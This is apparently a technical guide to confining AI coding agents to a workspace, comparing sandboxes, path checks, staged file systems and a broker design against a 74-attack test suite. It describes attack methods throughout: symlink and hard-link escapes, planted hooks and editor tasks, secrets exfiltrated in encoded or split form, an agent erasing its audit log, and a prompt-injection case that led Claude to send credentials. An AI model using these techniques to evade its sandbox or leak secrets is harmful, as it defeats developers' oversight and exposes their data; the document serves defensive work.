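**Staged changes.** Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one and holds every change until the user commits it. Unlike a writable root, it covers the whole disk, so an agent can edit a file in the home directory and the user can review that edit with the rest before committing it. The agent can't commit or abort the session's changes.

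YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from their names. An in-memory map records whether each changed path now leads to a new version, to an original file or to nothing. If the agent renames a large data file, YoloFS only updates the map, whereas an ordinary overlay file system would normally copy the whole file first. YoloFS also records each change to the map in a journal and adds a marker to the journal after every command, so the agent can see which files a command changed and return to the state before that command.

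Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and only the user's review could have stopped them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99 percent of the time with YoloFS, as often as without it, and with fewer questions to the user. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but the three misses show why the final decision shouldn't rest with the agent.

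Reading can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads a sensitive path for the first time, and saves the answer if the user chooses.

| | Disposable clone | Sandlock | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes uncommitted files | No | Yes | Yes |
| What comes back | Commits | Changed files | Changed files |
| Undo for a single command | Only by returning to an earlier commit | If each command has its own workspace | Yes |
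| Published tests | None of the isolation | Ten access checks, startup time and Redis, but not copy-on-write speed | Agent tasks and file system speed |

For most adapters, the clone is the best starting point because it needs only Git and a read-only mount, and developers already know how to review a branch. The other two are better for tasks that depend on uncommitted files. They need an extra check because the developer may have edited src/totals.py while the agent worked on its own version. Git detects such a conflict during a merge, but an adapter that copies files back has to compare hashes first, as it does before any other edit.

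### Files that other tools run later

A write inside the workspace can have effects outside it if another program later executes the file. When a developer opens "orders" in an editor, the editor may run a task that the agent defined, and the editor isn't in the agent's sandbox. Docker names several kinds of file that run during ordinary work. A Python virtual environment, a directory with a project's interpreter and libraries, belongs on the list too:

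| File or directory | What runs it | In plain "git diff" output? |
|---|---|---|
| .git/hooks | A commit, a push or another Git operation | No |
| .vscode/tasks.json, .idea | The editor, sometimes as soon as the project opens | Only if Git already tracks the file |
| Makefile, package.json | A build or an installation | Only if Git already tracks the file |
| .github/workflows | A server, after a push | Only if Git already tracks the file |
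| .venv | The developer's next Python command, or the editor | No, since projects normally ignore it |

Checking the hooks separately isn't enough, because plain "git diff" also omits new files until someone stages them. If "orders" had no .vscode directory before the session, a new task file there wouldn't appear in the diff. The adapter has to list untracked and ignored files as well. YoloFS has an advantage here because its review covers the whole file system, so it lists a changed hook like any other file.

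The first defence is to make these files read-only during the session. In a Codex permission profile for "orders", the rules could be:

```
default_permissions = "fix-orders"

[permissions.fix-orders]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.fix-orders.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".devcontainer" = "read"
".vscode" = "read"
".github" = "read"
".venv" = "read"
".idea" = "deny"
```

Extending the built-in `:workspace` profile keeps its protection for .codex. The last rule is meant for the case where "orders" has no .idea directory. On Linux, a "deny" rule can stop a command from creating a missing path, so it is safer for directories the project doesn't use. If the agent needs another Python package, it can create a second virtual environment in the temporary directory, and the adapter can delete that environment after the session.

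Some tasks legitimately change a build file or a workflow. The adapter can then lift the rule for the one file the task names and show the change to the user before anything runs it. Docker recommends treating the agent's files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This is still necessary with Docker's option to have the agent work on a separate branch, because the agent still has the full repository mounted.

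No list of such files is ever complete, because each new editor, package manager or test framework can add another file that runs automatically, and a project can define its own. Codex's list began with .git as a directory. OpenAI's developers then added .codex in *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, with tests checking that a command cannot write to the settings there or to a Git hook. Protection for pointer files, .agents and the missing .codex directory also came after the first version.

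The list can't include src/totals.py either, because the task is to edit that file. The adapter can run the tests and the first build inside the sandbox, but the next time the developer calculates an invoice, the edited code will run with the developer's permissions. Somebody has to read the change before that happens.

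## How do the approaches compare on the same attacks, and what do they cost?

Most containment tests try one mechanism against attacks chosen for it, so their results are hard to compare. Commey ran the same 74 attacks against several designs, from an agent with no restrictions to his own Zero-Trust Agent Cells, in which a sandboxed agent needs a broker for every operation.

The agent works on a small Python project under version control, with a password and an access key in its .env file. An SSH key, a shell start-up file and a second agent's workspace are outside the project. Each secret is a unique string, so finding it in a response or a test server's log proves that it leaked.

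After each attack, a checking program ignores the broker's reply and looks for the actual effect, such as a leaked secret, a changed file outside the workspace or an unauthorised commit in the history. If the attack planted a file, the checker runs Git or the planted interpreter, as a developer would after the session. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive editor, so for those the checker only confirms that the file contains the harmful command.

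A failed attack counts as held if a reviewer left one of its requests unanswered, and as blocked otherwise. Some attacks include a legitimate step, such as a commit after the agent has planted a hook. A simulated reviewer approves those steps, so they don't count as held.

A script sends the attacks because Commey assumes the attacker already controls the model. The counts therefore show which attacks work when tried, not how often a real agent would follow injected instructions.

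### Five configurations

The simplest defence is an allowlist that accepts only relative paths without "..", listed Git subcommands and listed network hosts. It never resolves links or asks for approval. The next configuration adds a Seatbelt sandbox around each command. The command can read the whole disk but can write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and it has no network access. The agent's own file tools stay outside this sandbox. The last two configurations use Commey's broker, and the second of them also puts a sandbox around the agent's process.

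| Kind of attack | No defence | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) | 0 (5 held) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) | 0 (2 held) |
| Files planted for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) | 0 (5 held) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) | 2 (1 held) |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
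| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total successful | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13 held) | 2 (14 held) |

All 74 attacks succeed with no defence. Eleven of them target signed requests or stored approvals, which the first three configurations don't have, so these attacks automatically count as successes against them. Of the other 63 attacks, the allowlist fails to stop 55 and the command sandbox fails to stop 45.

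With the broker alone, the agent's process could read the SSH key directly, edit the stored approvals and erase the log. Adding the sandbox around the process stopped all ten attacks of this kind. This is good evidence that checks on tool calls need to be combined with limits on the process that makes the calls.

The two attacks that beat the full system sent the access key to a permitted server, once in an encoded form and once in two pieces. The broker searches outgoing requests for recognisable secrets, so it missed both. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar failure in Claude Cowork, the company's commercial desktop agent. Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's service, and an attacker used a planted file to make it send a user's files through that service to the attacker's account. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

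When Commey removed the approval step, 13 of the 14 held attacks succeeded, so the low total depends on a reviewer refusing them.

### What happened to the file-system attacks

The allowlist's lexical check blocked four of the 15 file-system attacks, one that used ".." and three that used an absolute path. Adding the command sandbox blocked four more, all of which tried to make Git start a program.

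The sandbox didn't stop any of the attacks through links, because the agent's file tools opened those links outside the sandbox. Of the seven attacks that remained, three used symbolic links to read or write outside the workspace, and four read .env inside it, either directly or under another name. Sandboxing only the commands therefore doesn't fix an adapter's lexical check on its file tools.

The full system blocked ten of the 15 attacks and held five for review: the four reads of .env and an attempt to create an embedded Git repository.

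Removing path resolution from the policy rules in an ablation lets five more attacks succeed. Two read .env through existing links, one reads it through a link that a script creates, one writes an editor task through a linked directory, and one redirects a link after approval. All five involve protected files inside the workspace. The three attacks through links that lead outside the workspace still fail, so this ablation doesn't measure the value of a containment check. The allowlist's results are better evidence of that value, because the allowlist never resolves links and stops none of those three attacks.

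### Ten disclosed incidents

Ten of the attacks reproduce incidents that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none of them. Adding the command sandbox stopped the four in which a command tried to act outside the workspace. The six it missed either wrote through a link or left something in the workspace that another program would later run or act on.

The full system blocked seven requests and held three. The held requests would have written an editor task, a hook for another agent, and a file that makes a directory look like a Git repository.

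Commey reproduced only the mechanism of each incident in his own environment and didn't run the affected products. The results therefore don't show whether current versions of those products are vulnerable.

### How far to trust the counts

The evaluation comes from a preprint by one author, who built the system, wrote the attacks and decided what counted as success. While building the suite and reviewing his code, he found eight flaws and fixed them all before the final run, so the test helped him improve the full system but not the simpler configurations. He reports that extending the suite kept turning up new aliases for files. The two successful attacks are best read as the known failures that remain in this suite, and another author's suite might find more.

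The test used one small project on macOS and a client that Commey wrote, not a commercial agent. A large repository with many build tools would probably cause different failures.

The command sandbox imitates commercial ones but differs from them in places. For example, it lets commands read everything, while the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists settings that deny reads or hide particular credentials, so a carefully configured Claude Code might stop some of the reads that the imitation allowed. The imitation also leaves the agent's file tools outside the sandbox, which was the design choice that mattered most for links. Claude Code does the same, but Codex does not.

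Even the strictest configuration lets the agent edit the workspace, so none of them is read-only. The suite also doesn't test Git identity binding in isolation. The broker always runs Git on a fixed repository, but no attack starts the agent in the wrong clone or at the wrong revision.

### Other comparisons

Rashidi's July 2026 survey, which predates Commey's preprint, covers five papers on isolation and six on access control. None of these papers compares its mechanism with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark, so they don't show whether one kind of defence works better or whether the two work best together.

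Rashidi also criticises researchers for testing defences against attacks they wrote themselves. He contrasts this with a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Between 69 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. Commey's evaluation helps with the lack of a shared test, but not with the problem of author-written attacks. Rashidi's search wasn't exhaustive, so he may have missed an earlier comparison.

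In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested parts of what Commey left out. Codex's read-only sandbox prevented every lasting file change in sets of 33, 55 and 28 test cases, and the version with a writable workspace protected all eight targets inside .git. This is useful independent evidence for a read-only mode, but it applies only to commands that run in the sandbox, and Li didn't test whether those commands could read secrets.

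*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They showed that access checks apply to individual tools, so a write that the file tool refuses can still go through the shell. The experiments test whether a boundary exists but do not estimate how often an attack would succeed.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares sandbox engines on criteria such as attack surface, past vulnerabilities and patching speed. The comparison can help an adapter's developer choose an engine, but it doesn't test how the adapter checks a workspace.

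### Nine problems and six approaches

None of these studies compares all the approaches an adapter can use, so the following table is based on reasoning about how each mechanism works. Each column assumes the adapter uses only that approach. The sandbox covers the agent and everything it starts, and lets them read the whole disk.

"Writes only" means that the approach blocks writing but permits reading. "File tools only" means that a command can still do the same thing.

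| Problem | Working directory | Lexical check | Real path | Descriptor-based access | Git identity | Read-only sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute path to /work/billing | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops | Misses | Writes only |
| Path in /work/orders-old | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops | Misses | Writes only |
| The "shared" link | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops | Misses | Writes only |
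| Hard link to a billing file | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Writes only |
| Swap after the check | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Writes only |
| Agent started in the wrong clone | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Writes only |
| Child process writing outside | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Secret read outside | Misses | File tools only | File tools only | File tools only | Misses | Misses |
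| Planted file run later | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May detect | Stops |

**Working directory.** Setting it refuses nothing, so it misses every problem in the table.

The lexical check's entry for neighbouring directories assumes that the check compares whole path components. The Git identity check misses an agent's edits in the neighbouring directory /work/orders-old because /work/orders still matches its record.

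Descriptor-based access doesn't protect against hard links, because the file it opens is the same one the adapter checked. The table doesn't cover extra rules, such as asking for approval when a file has more than one name.

The swap entry for descriptor-based access assumes that the adapter also compares the opened file with the one it checked. After a swap, the sandbox still blocks writes, but the agent can read the substituted file.

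If the agent is given the wrong clone as its root, such as /work/orders-copy, all three path checks accept the files in it because those files are inside the root. Git identity binding catches the error only if its record includes a location. A read-only sandbox prevents the agent from damaging the wrong clone, but the agent can still review the wrong code and report on it.

**Child processes.** Only the sandbox stops these writes, because the adapter never receives their paths.

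Rules that hide secrets from an agent protect them better than the agent's own judgement. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

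A planted file usually has a path inside the workspace, so every path check accepts it, and the Git comparison at the end of a task may miss it. The read-only sandbox stops the agent from creating such a file but does not protect against one that was in the repository before the session.

Commey's attacks cover seven of these rows at least roughly, but don't include a neighbouring directory with a similar name or a start in the wrong clone. Where his configurations match a column, his results agree with the table. For example, the lexical check stopped absolute paths but missed links, and the command sandbox blocked a script from writing outside the workspace but let it read the SSH key.

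### Delay and lost work

Commey found that a request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds to pass through his system's broker. About 3.6 milliseconds of that go to authentication, mainly because the broker writes a record to disk to prevent replays. Reading a small file also takes 4.0 milliseconds, so resolving and checking its path adds very little. An adapter that checks paths in its own process doesn't need signed requests, so it would probably avoid most of the delay.

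The system adds 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to a program's running time, with the smallest increase for a command that prints a line of text and the largest for Python. For `git status`, the command sandbox accounts for 5.1 of the 9.5 extra milliseconds. Wang and Zheng measured a similar start-up overhead of about 5 milliseconds for Sandlock on Linux.

At these speeds, 1,000 file reads and 100 Python commands would add about six seconds to a session. Most developers wouldn't notice, since the agent spends far longer waiting for the model. The delay could be longer when several agents share a broker, because the broker handles one request at a time and a long test run makes the other agents wait.

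The work that the full system blocks matters more. It completed 43 of 46 single operations, such as editing a file, running tests or making a reviewed commit. It refused the other three, which were starting a child process, creating a virtual environment and letting a Python script read .env. The three configurations without the broker completed all 46.

Commey also tried seven complete workflows, each of which ended at its first failure. The full system finished four:

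| Workflow | Result | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a feature, test and commit | Completed | |
| Edit documentation, test and commit | Completed | |
| Generate and inspect a report | Completed | |
| Change editor settings after review | Completed | |
| Create a virtual environment | Failed | Protected files |
| Build with a child process | Failed | Ban on starting processes |
| Edit a file and commit it without staging | Failed | Unsupported commit option |

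The workflows give a better idea of the practical burden than the single operations do, because one refused step can make a whole task fail. None of the three failures comes from resolving paths or opening files through descriptors. An adapter can use those checks without accepting the same restrictions, but it then needs another way to handle leftover processes.

Someone also has to maintain the extra code. Commey's system has 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting tests and libraries, and its eight flaws show that such code is easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation layers were dependable, and the part that failed was a network proxy the company had written itself. Both cases are a reason to use the kernel's restrictions where they suffice and write custom checks only for what they can't express.

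Even a ready-made sandbox takes some work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

### The cost of asking the user

Commey's system asked for approval eight times in the 46 operations. A simulated reviewer approved every request, so the test measured how often the system would interrupt a developer, but not whether a person would notice a harmful request among the harmless ones.

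Claude Code users approve 93 percent of requests, which suggests that many people wouldn't review each one carefully, and Anthropic says users pay less attention as the prompts add up. Most requests are probably harmless, though, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the task as a whole instead of each step.

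Sandboxing lets an adapter prompt for permission less often. In October 2025, Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer permission prompts with its sandbox in internal use. Much of the reduction probably comes from a default setting, described in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, that lets most sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

Both percentages come from Anthropic, which gives no sample size. Its employees may also use Claude Code differently from other developers. The 84 percent figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

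## How are the checks put together and tested?

The order of the checks matters because most of them rely on an earlier result. For the rounding error in "orders", a complete run looks like this:

```
run(task):
    1  get the assignment from the orchestrator   (root, commit, branch, scope)
    2  resolve /work/orders and keep the directory open
    3  read the Git pointers and HEAD, and compare them with the assignment
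    4  build the sandbox policy from the results of steps 2 and 3
    5  run harmless probes inside the sandbox
    6  read HEAD again, then start the agent
    7  check every file-tool call before carrying it out
    8  stop every process, then compare identity and changes
    if a step fails or cannot finish:   stop and report which one
```

The adapter must have the assignment before the model produces any output. NVD records a 2025 flaw in Codex where a directory named by the model could become the writable root.

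Step 3 reads a few small files as text, so it can safely come before the sandbox. If the adapter also needs Git, for example to list uncommitted changes, it starts a separate read-only sandbox for that one command. Step 6 repeats the HEAD comparison because the developer may have switched branches while the probes ran.

In step 6, the whole agent process should start inside a boundary. Anthropic advises this for Claude Code sessions that skip permission prompts, and the advice also suits an adapter that runs unattended.

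Several swaps look harmless but aren't:

| Change in order | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Git identity before the root | If /work/orders is a link and someone redirects it in between, the adapter verifies one repository and confines the agent to another |
| Sandbox before Git identity | In a linked worktree, the policy can't protect a common directory that the adapter hasn't found yet |
| Agent before the probes | The agent may already have run commands when the adapter learns that the sandbox doesn't work |
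| Agent before the file-tool checks | The first few reads and edits go through unchecked |
| Final comparison before stopping processes | A leftover program can change a file after the adapter has accepted it |

An adapter can end a session by sending the Agent Client Protocol's close request, which requires an agent that supports it to cancel its ongoing work. A program left running by an earlier command may keep running after this, so the adapter must still stop any remaining descendant processes itself.

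### Proving that the sandbox works

A sandbox may not be running even if it is enabled in the settings. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, bubblewrap may be installed but fail because the default security policy stops it from creating the namespaces it needs.

Apache Magpie's *Codex first-class harness*, a guide to running a set of shared agent instructions on Codex, describes a static check that reads the configuration and a second test that gives Codex's rule checker three GitHub commands without running them. The second test passes if the rule checker allows one command, prompts for one and forbids one. The guide warns that passing doesn't prove that the operating system enforces the rules, and that showing this requires live probes.

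For a live probe, the adapter creates a marker file outside the workspace, in a directory where the developer can normally write. It then starts a small program through the same route as the agent's commands. The program prints a random string and tries to overwrite the marker. The probe passes only if the string comes back and the marker is unchanged. The string is needed because the marker would also be unchanged if the program never started.

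The adapter should also run the program once without the sandbox and confirm that the overwrite succeeds. Otherwise, ordinary file permissions might explain why the overwrite failed in the sandbox. Similar probes can try to connect to a listener on the same machine or read a marker that the policy is meant to hide.

Anthropic documents a manual sandbox test for Claude Code, in which the user asks Claude to run a few commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home directory. Commands typed at Claude Code's own shell prompt normally run outside the sandbox, so they usually don't test it. The user also has to decline any offer to retry a failed command without the sandbox.

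### Reviewing and editing

The same procedure serves both kinds of task, with different settings:

| | Review of "orders" | Fix for the rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A commit | A commit, a branch and the scope src/, tests/ |
| Codex profile | `:read-only` | An extension of `:workspace` with more protected paths |
| Probes inside the workspace | Every write must fail | A write in src must succeed, and one in .git must fail |
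| File tools | Reading only | Reading, and editing within the scope |
| Final comparison | Any change needs an explanation | HEAD must match the record, and every changed path must be in scope |
| Result | Text | A commit that the adapter makes |

A file that changes during a review may not mean that the sandbox failed, because the developer may have saved something. Reviewing an exported copy of the commit removes that ambiguity.

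Signing is another reason for the adapter to make the commit. Apache Magpie found that signed commits fail inside Claude Code's Linux sandbox when a filter blocks Unix sockets, because Git can't reach the program that holds the key. No path rule fixes this, so signed commits have to run outside the sandbox. If the adapter makes the commit, the agent doesn't need that exemption, but the adapter must choose the signing program itself because the repository's configuration can name one.

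Linked worktrees need an extra check under Claude Code. To let commits work, its sandbox permits writes to the main repository's shared .git directory, except for the hooks and the configuration. An agent in /work/orders-fix could therefore move the branch that the developer has open in /work/orders. The adapter should record which commit each branch points to at the start and compare again at the end.

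The final comparison can also find files that the agent didn't create. On Linux, Claude Code puts empty read-only placeholders at some protected paths while a command runs, and a killed session can leave them behind. An adapter can ignore a placeholder if it is empty and Claude Code's diagnostic command lists it, but the adapter shouldn't ignore every new file at a protected path.

### Failing closed

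A check fails closed if an error leads to a refusal. It fails open if the operation goes ahead anyway.

Claude Code fails open when it can't start its sandbox. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, it shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation. The current edition describes the same fallback but doesn't mention the warning, so an adapter shouldn't count on detecting one. Setting failIfUnavailable to true makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. That setting neither turns the sandbox on nor prevents retries outside it, so an adapter needs three:

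```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The adapter should pass these on the command line. When it does, Claude Code 2.1.285 and later also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, such as a list of commands to run outside it. The developer's own settings can still contain such a list, so the adapter has to check those too.

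There is a reasonable case for the default. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so a team that made sandbox failure fatal would lock out its Windows users until they moved to a Linux environment. Automatic approval is also meant for sandboxed commands, so without the sandbox a developer at a terminal may get ordinary permission prompts. But someone who turned the sandbox on wanted its protection and may miss a single warning. Either choice is defensible for a developer at a terminal, but an unattended adapter should always fail closed, because nobody is there to read the warning or answer the prompts.

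According to OpenAI, if bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses a built-in copy and shows a warning, so commands stay sandboxed. Codex looks for bubblewrap only outside the current working directory, so that a repository can't supply its own version there. Bubblewrap can't work on the first version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, so commands fail there. In April 2026, OpenAI replaced the obscure error message with one that gives the actual reason.

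Codex's configuration fails closed in smaller ways too. According to OpenAI, Codex rejects a write rule that the current platform can't enforce, keeps access restricted if the table of file rules is empty, and doesn't build the sandbox if the search for files that match a "deny" pattern fails.

Safety checks are weaker when they run in hooks. Apache Magpie warns that Codex skips a hook the user hasn't trusted and lets the command continue if a hook crashes or times out. If the hook's code is in the workspace, the agent can also edit it without triggering a new trust review. An adapter should keep such code outside every writable root and use the hook in addition to the sandbox, not as a replacement.

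Because the checks fail closed, an attacker can stop the agent by putting, for example, a loop of symbolic links in a repository. The delay is easier to recover from than an overwritten project. But the error message should show which check failed, or the developer may turn off all the checks to get back to work.

### Resumed sessions

A stored session may be days old, and its directory may have changed since. The Agent Client Protocol lets a client return to a session by loading it, which replays the conversation to the client, or by resuming it, which restores the session without the replay. In both cases, the client must give the session's original cwd, but it sends the list of extra roots again and may change it.

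Under the protocol, agents should not treat replayed history as permission. If last week's conversation includes the user's approval to read /work/billing, the agent should ask again before reading it.

The same cwd path can later point to a different directory, so the adapter repeats steps 1 to 5 and compares HEAD with the last value it recorded. It also needs to probe the sandbox again, because an update to the agent or the operating system may have changed what works.

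Tool servers also restart when a session resumes, and they may run outside the sandbox. The protocol advises clients not to send a local server definition read from a workspace file until the user has approved its exact command, arguments and environment variable names. Otherwise an agent could edit the file in one session and have its own program started in the next.

The Zed editor stores a directory with each past session. In *ACP*, a change to Zed's source code, Ben Brandt made the editor use that directory only if it is in one of the open project's folders. Otherwise, Zed uses the project's first folder. Brandt's three tests cover a subdirectory, an unrelated path and a path that leaves the project through "..".

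Brandt's check looks only at the text of the path, so it would accept /work/orders/shared even though that path leads to the billing project. If no folder is open, the code falls back to the user's home directory, which is far too broad for an adapter. The ordinary fallback is also risky. If the stored conversation was about /work/orders-copy and the editor continues it in /work/orders, the model would be editing files that may differ from the ones in its conversation history. An adapter should refuse to resume and let the user start a new session.

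### A test plan

The tests need a disposable copy of the /work directory, restored before each one. Every place the agent mustn't reach gets a marker file with its own random string. There should be at least one negative test for each known gap:

| Gap | Setup | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | A marker in /work/orders-old | The marker is unchanged and its string appears in no output |
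| Link out of the workspace | A marker behind "shared" | The same |
| Broken link | A link to a missing path outside | No file appears at that path |
| Hard link | A second name for an outside marker | The marker is unchanged |
| Swap after the check | A directory that changes during repeated reads | The outside string never appears |
| Program named in Git's configuration | A harmless program that would create a marker | No marker appears |
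| Child process | A test script that writes outside | The marker is unchanged |
| File that another tool runs later | An attempt to create an editor task | No such file exists |
| Wrong clone or revision | An assignment that doesn't match the directory | The agent never starts |
| Missing sandbox | A machine without the sandbox program | The agent never starts |

Each test should check the disk without relying on the adapter's reply, because an adapter may report a refusal after part of a write has happened, or report success for a write that went to the wrong location.

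Every negative test also needs a control run with the defences off, in which the marker does change. Commey used his unrestricted configuration as this control, to show that each attack could reach its goal. He also had a separate outcome, invalid, for trials in which a probe's output was unreadable or a listener failed to start. His analysis produced no results while any invalid trial remained, which kept crashed tests from being mistaken for working defences.

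An adapter that refuses everything would pass the whole table, so the plan needs positive tests too. The agent should be able to:

- edit a file through a link that stays inside the workspace
- work in a repository whose own path contains a link
- work in a linked worktree, and in a clone that shares hard-linked objects with another
- create a file in a directory that doesn't exist yet
- run a test suite that needs temporary files
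- resume a session after its own last commit

Some of the logic can be tested without running the agent. Apache Magpie's guide tests its command guard with two made-up events, a request for git status and a commit that would skip the hooks. The guard should produce no output for the first and deny the second. The test is quick enough to run on every code change, but it doesn't show that the agent calls the guard.

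The live tests need to be repeated after every upgrade of the agent, Git or the operating system. Magpie's guide recommends pinning a minimum tested version of Codex and repeating the rule tests on upgrades, though it states that Magpie hasn't declared a minimum version. It also recommends testing the roots that take effect in each worktree.

### Keeping two sets of rules in agreement

An adapter usually enforces its path rules in two places: its own code for file tools, and the sandbox for commands. The same rule text can mean different things in each. In Claude Code's sandbox settings, /work/billing is an absolute path, but in a permission rule for the Read or Edit tool it is a path inside the project, and the absolute path is written //work/billing. Someone who copies the line from the sandbox settings into a permission rule protects the billing project from commands but not from the edit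 tool.

Commey generates the sandbox's rules from the broker's, so there is only one list to maintain, but the translation can still introduce errors. His broker applies the first rule that matches a path, while Seatbelt applies the last, so the translation has to reverse the rules. It also has to convert each file pattern into Seatbelt's notation without changing how it treats letter case and line breaks.

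To test the result, Commey tried 52 combinations of a path and a kind of access on both the broker and the sandbox. The tests covered nested directories, exceptions, unusual letter case, overlapping rules and names that contain a line break. All 52 outcomes matched the ones Commey had written down beforehand. In three cases, the broker and the sandbox are meant to differ. For example, if a rule restricts only reading, the sandbox also blocks writing, because a program that can rename a protected file can move it to a path the rule doesn't cover.

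Specifying the differences in advance is the best part of this design, since nobody can explain away an unexpected one later. But the test covers only how the rules match paths. Three of the eight flaws that Commey found in his own system arose elsewhere between the broker and the sandbox:

| What drifted apart | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The sandbox protected the files in a directory but not the directory's name, so a program could rename another directory into its place | Protect every directory that a rule names |
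| The broker copied a file name into the sandbox's policy without escaping it, so the name could change the policy | Escape every name |
| The broker noticed files with a second name, but the sandbox matched only names | Refuse to start a program while such a file exists |

The first came from an operation that changes many paths at once, the second from how the policy was written, and the third from a property that isn't visible in any path. A longer list of paths would probably not have caught any of them, so each needs its own regression test.

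Dropping the second set of rules isn't a good way to avoid the problem. When Commey removed the path rules from the command sandbox, seven more attacks succeeded, even though commands were still confined to the workspace.

### What a run should record

Someone who wasn't present should be able to work out what the agent was allowed to do and what it changed. For the rounding error, a record with invented values might contain:

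```
assignment   invoice-rounding, editing, scope src/ and tests/
root         /work/orders   device 2049, inode 786434
start        commit 9b1c7e04..., branch refs/heads/invoice-rounding
policy       full text of the sandbox rules, and its hash
versions     adapter, agent, Git, operating system
probes       outside write refused, workspace write succeeded, network refused
refusals     shared/report.txt -> /work/billing/report.txt, outside the root
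approvals    none
end          commit 41d0aa97..., changed src/totals.py, tests/test_totals.py
not tested   reading outside the workspace
```

The policy must be the one in force after the program merges all its settings files. A refusal must show both the requested path and the resolved path, because "shared/report.txt" alone doesn't explain the decision. The last line follows Apache Magpie's guide, under which a setup check should report untested properties instead of implying that everything passed.

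A plain text log is easy to alter. In Commey's system, each entry contains the broker's signature and a hash of the previous entry, so changing, reordering or removing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The exception is removing entries from the end, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect that, another party has to keep the hash of the latest entry, and the orchestrator is a natural choice.

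The log also fails closed. If the broker can't write the entry that comes before an operation, it doesn't carry the operation out. If it can't write the entry that comes after, it can only report the problem, because the operation has already happened. Signing and storing an entry takes about 0.12 milliseconds, partly because Commey didn't force each entry to disk, which means a power failure could lose the last few.

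With the record and the repository, a third party can verify the signatures, check that the final commit descends from the assigned one, and list the changed paths again. The refusals are harder to verify because the only evidence for them is the adapter's own log. The log also doesn't list the files a test script opened.

The record should leave out secrets. Commey's log stores a hash of each request's parameters next to a short summary. The Agent Client Protocol advises agents not to log environment variables or request headers they receive for tool servers, because these can contain credentials.
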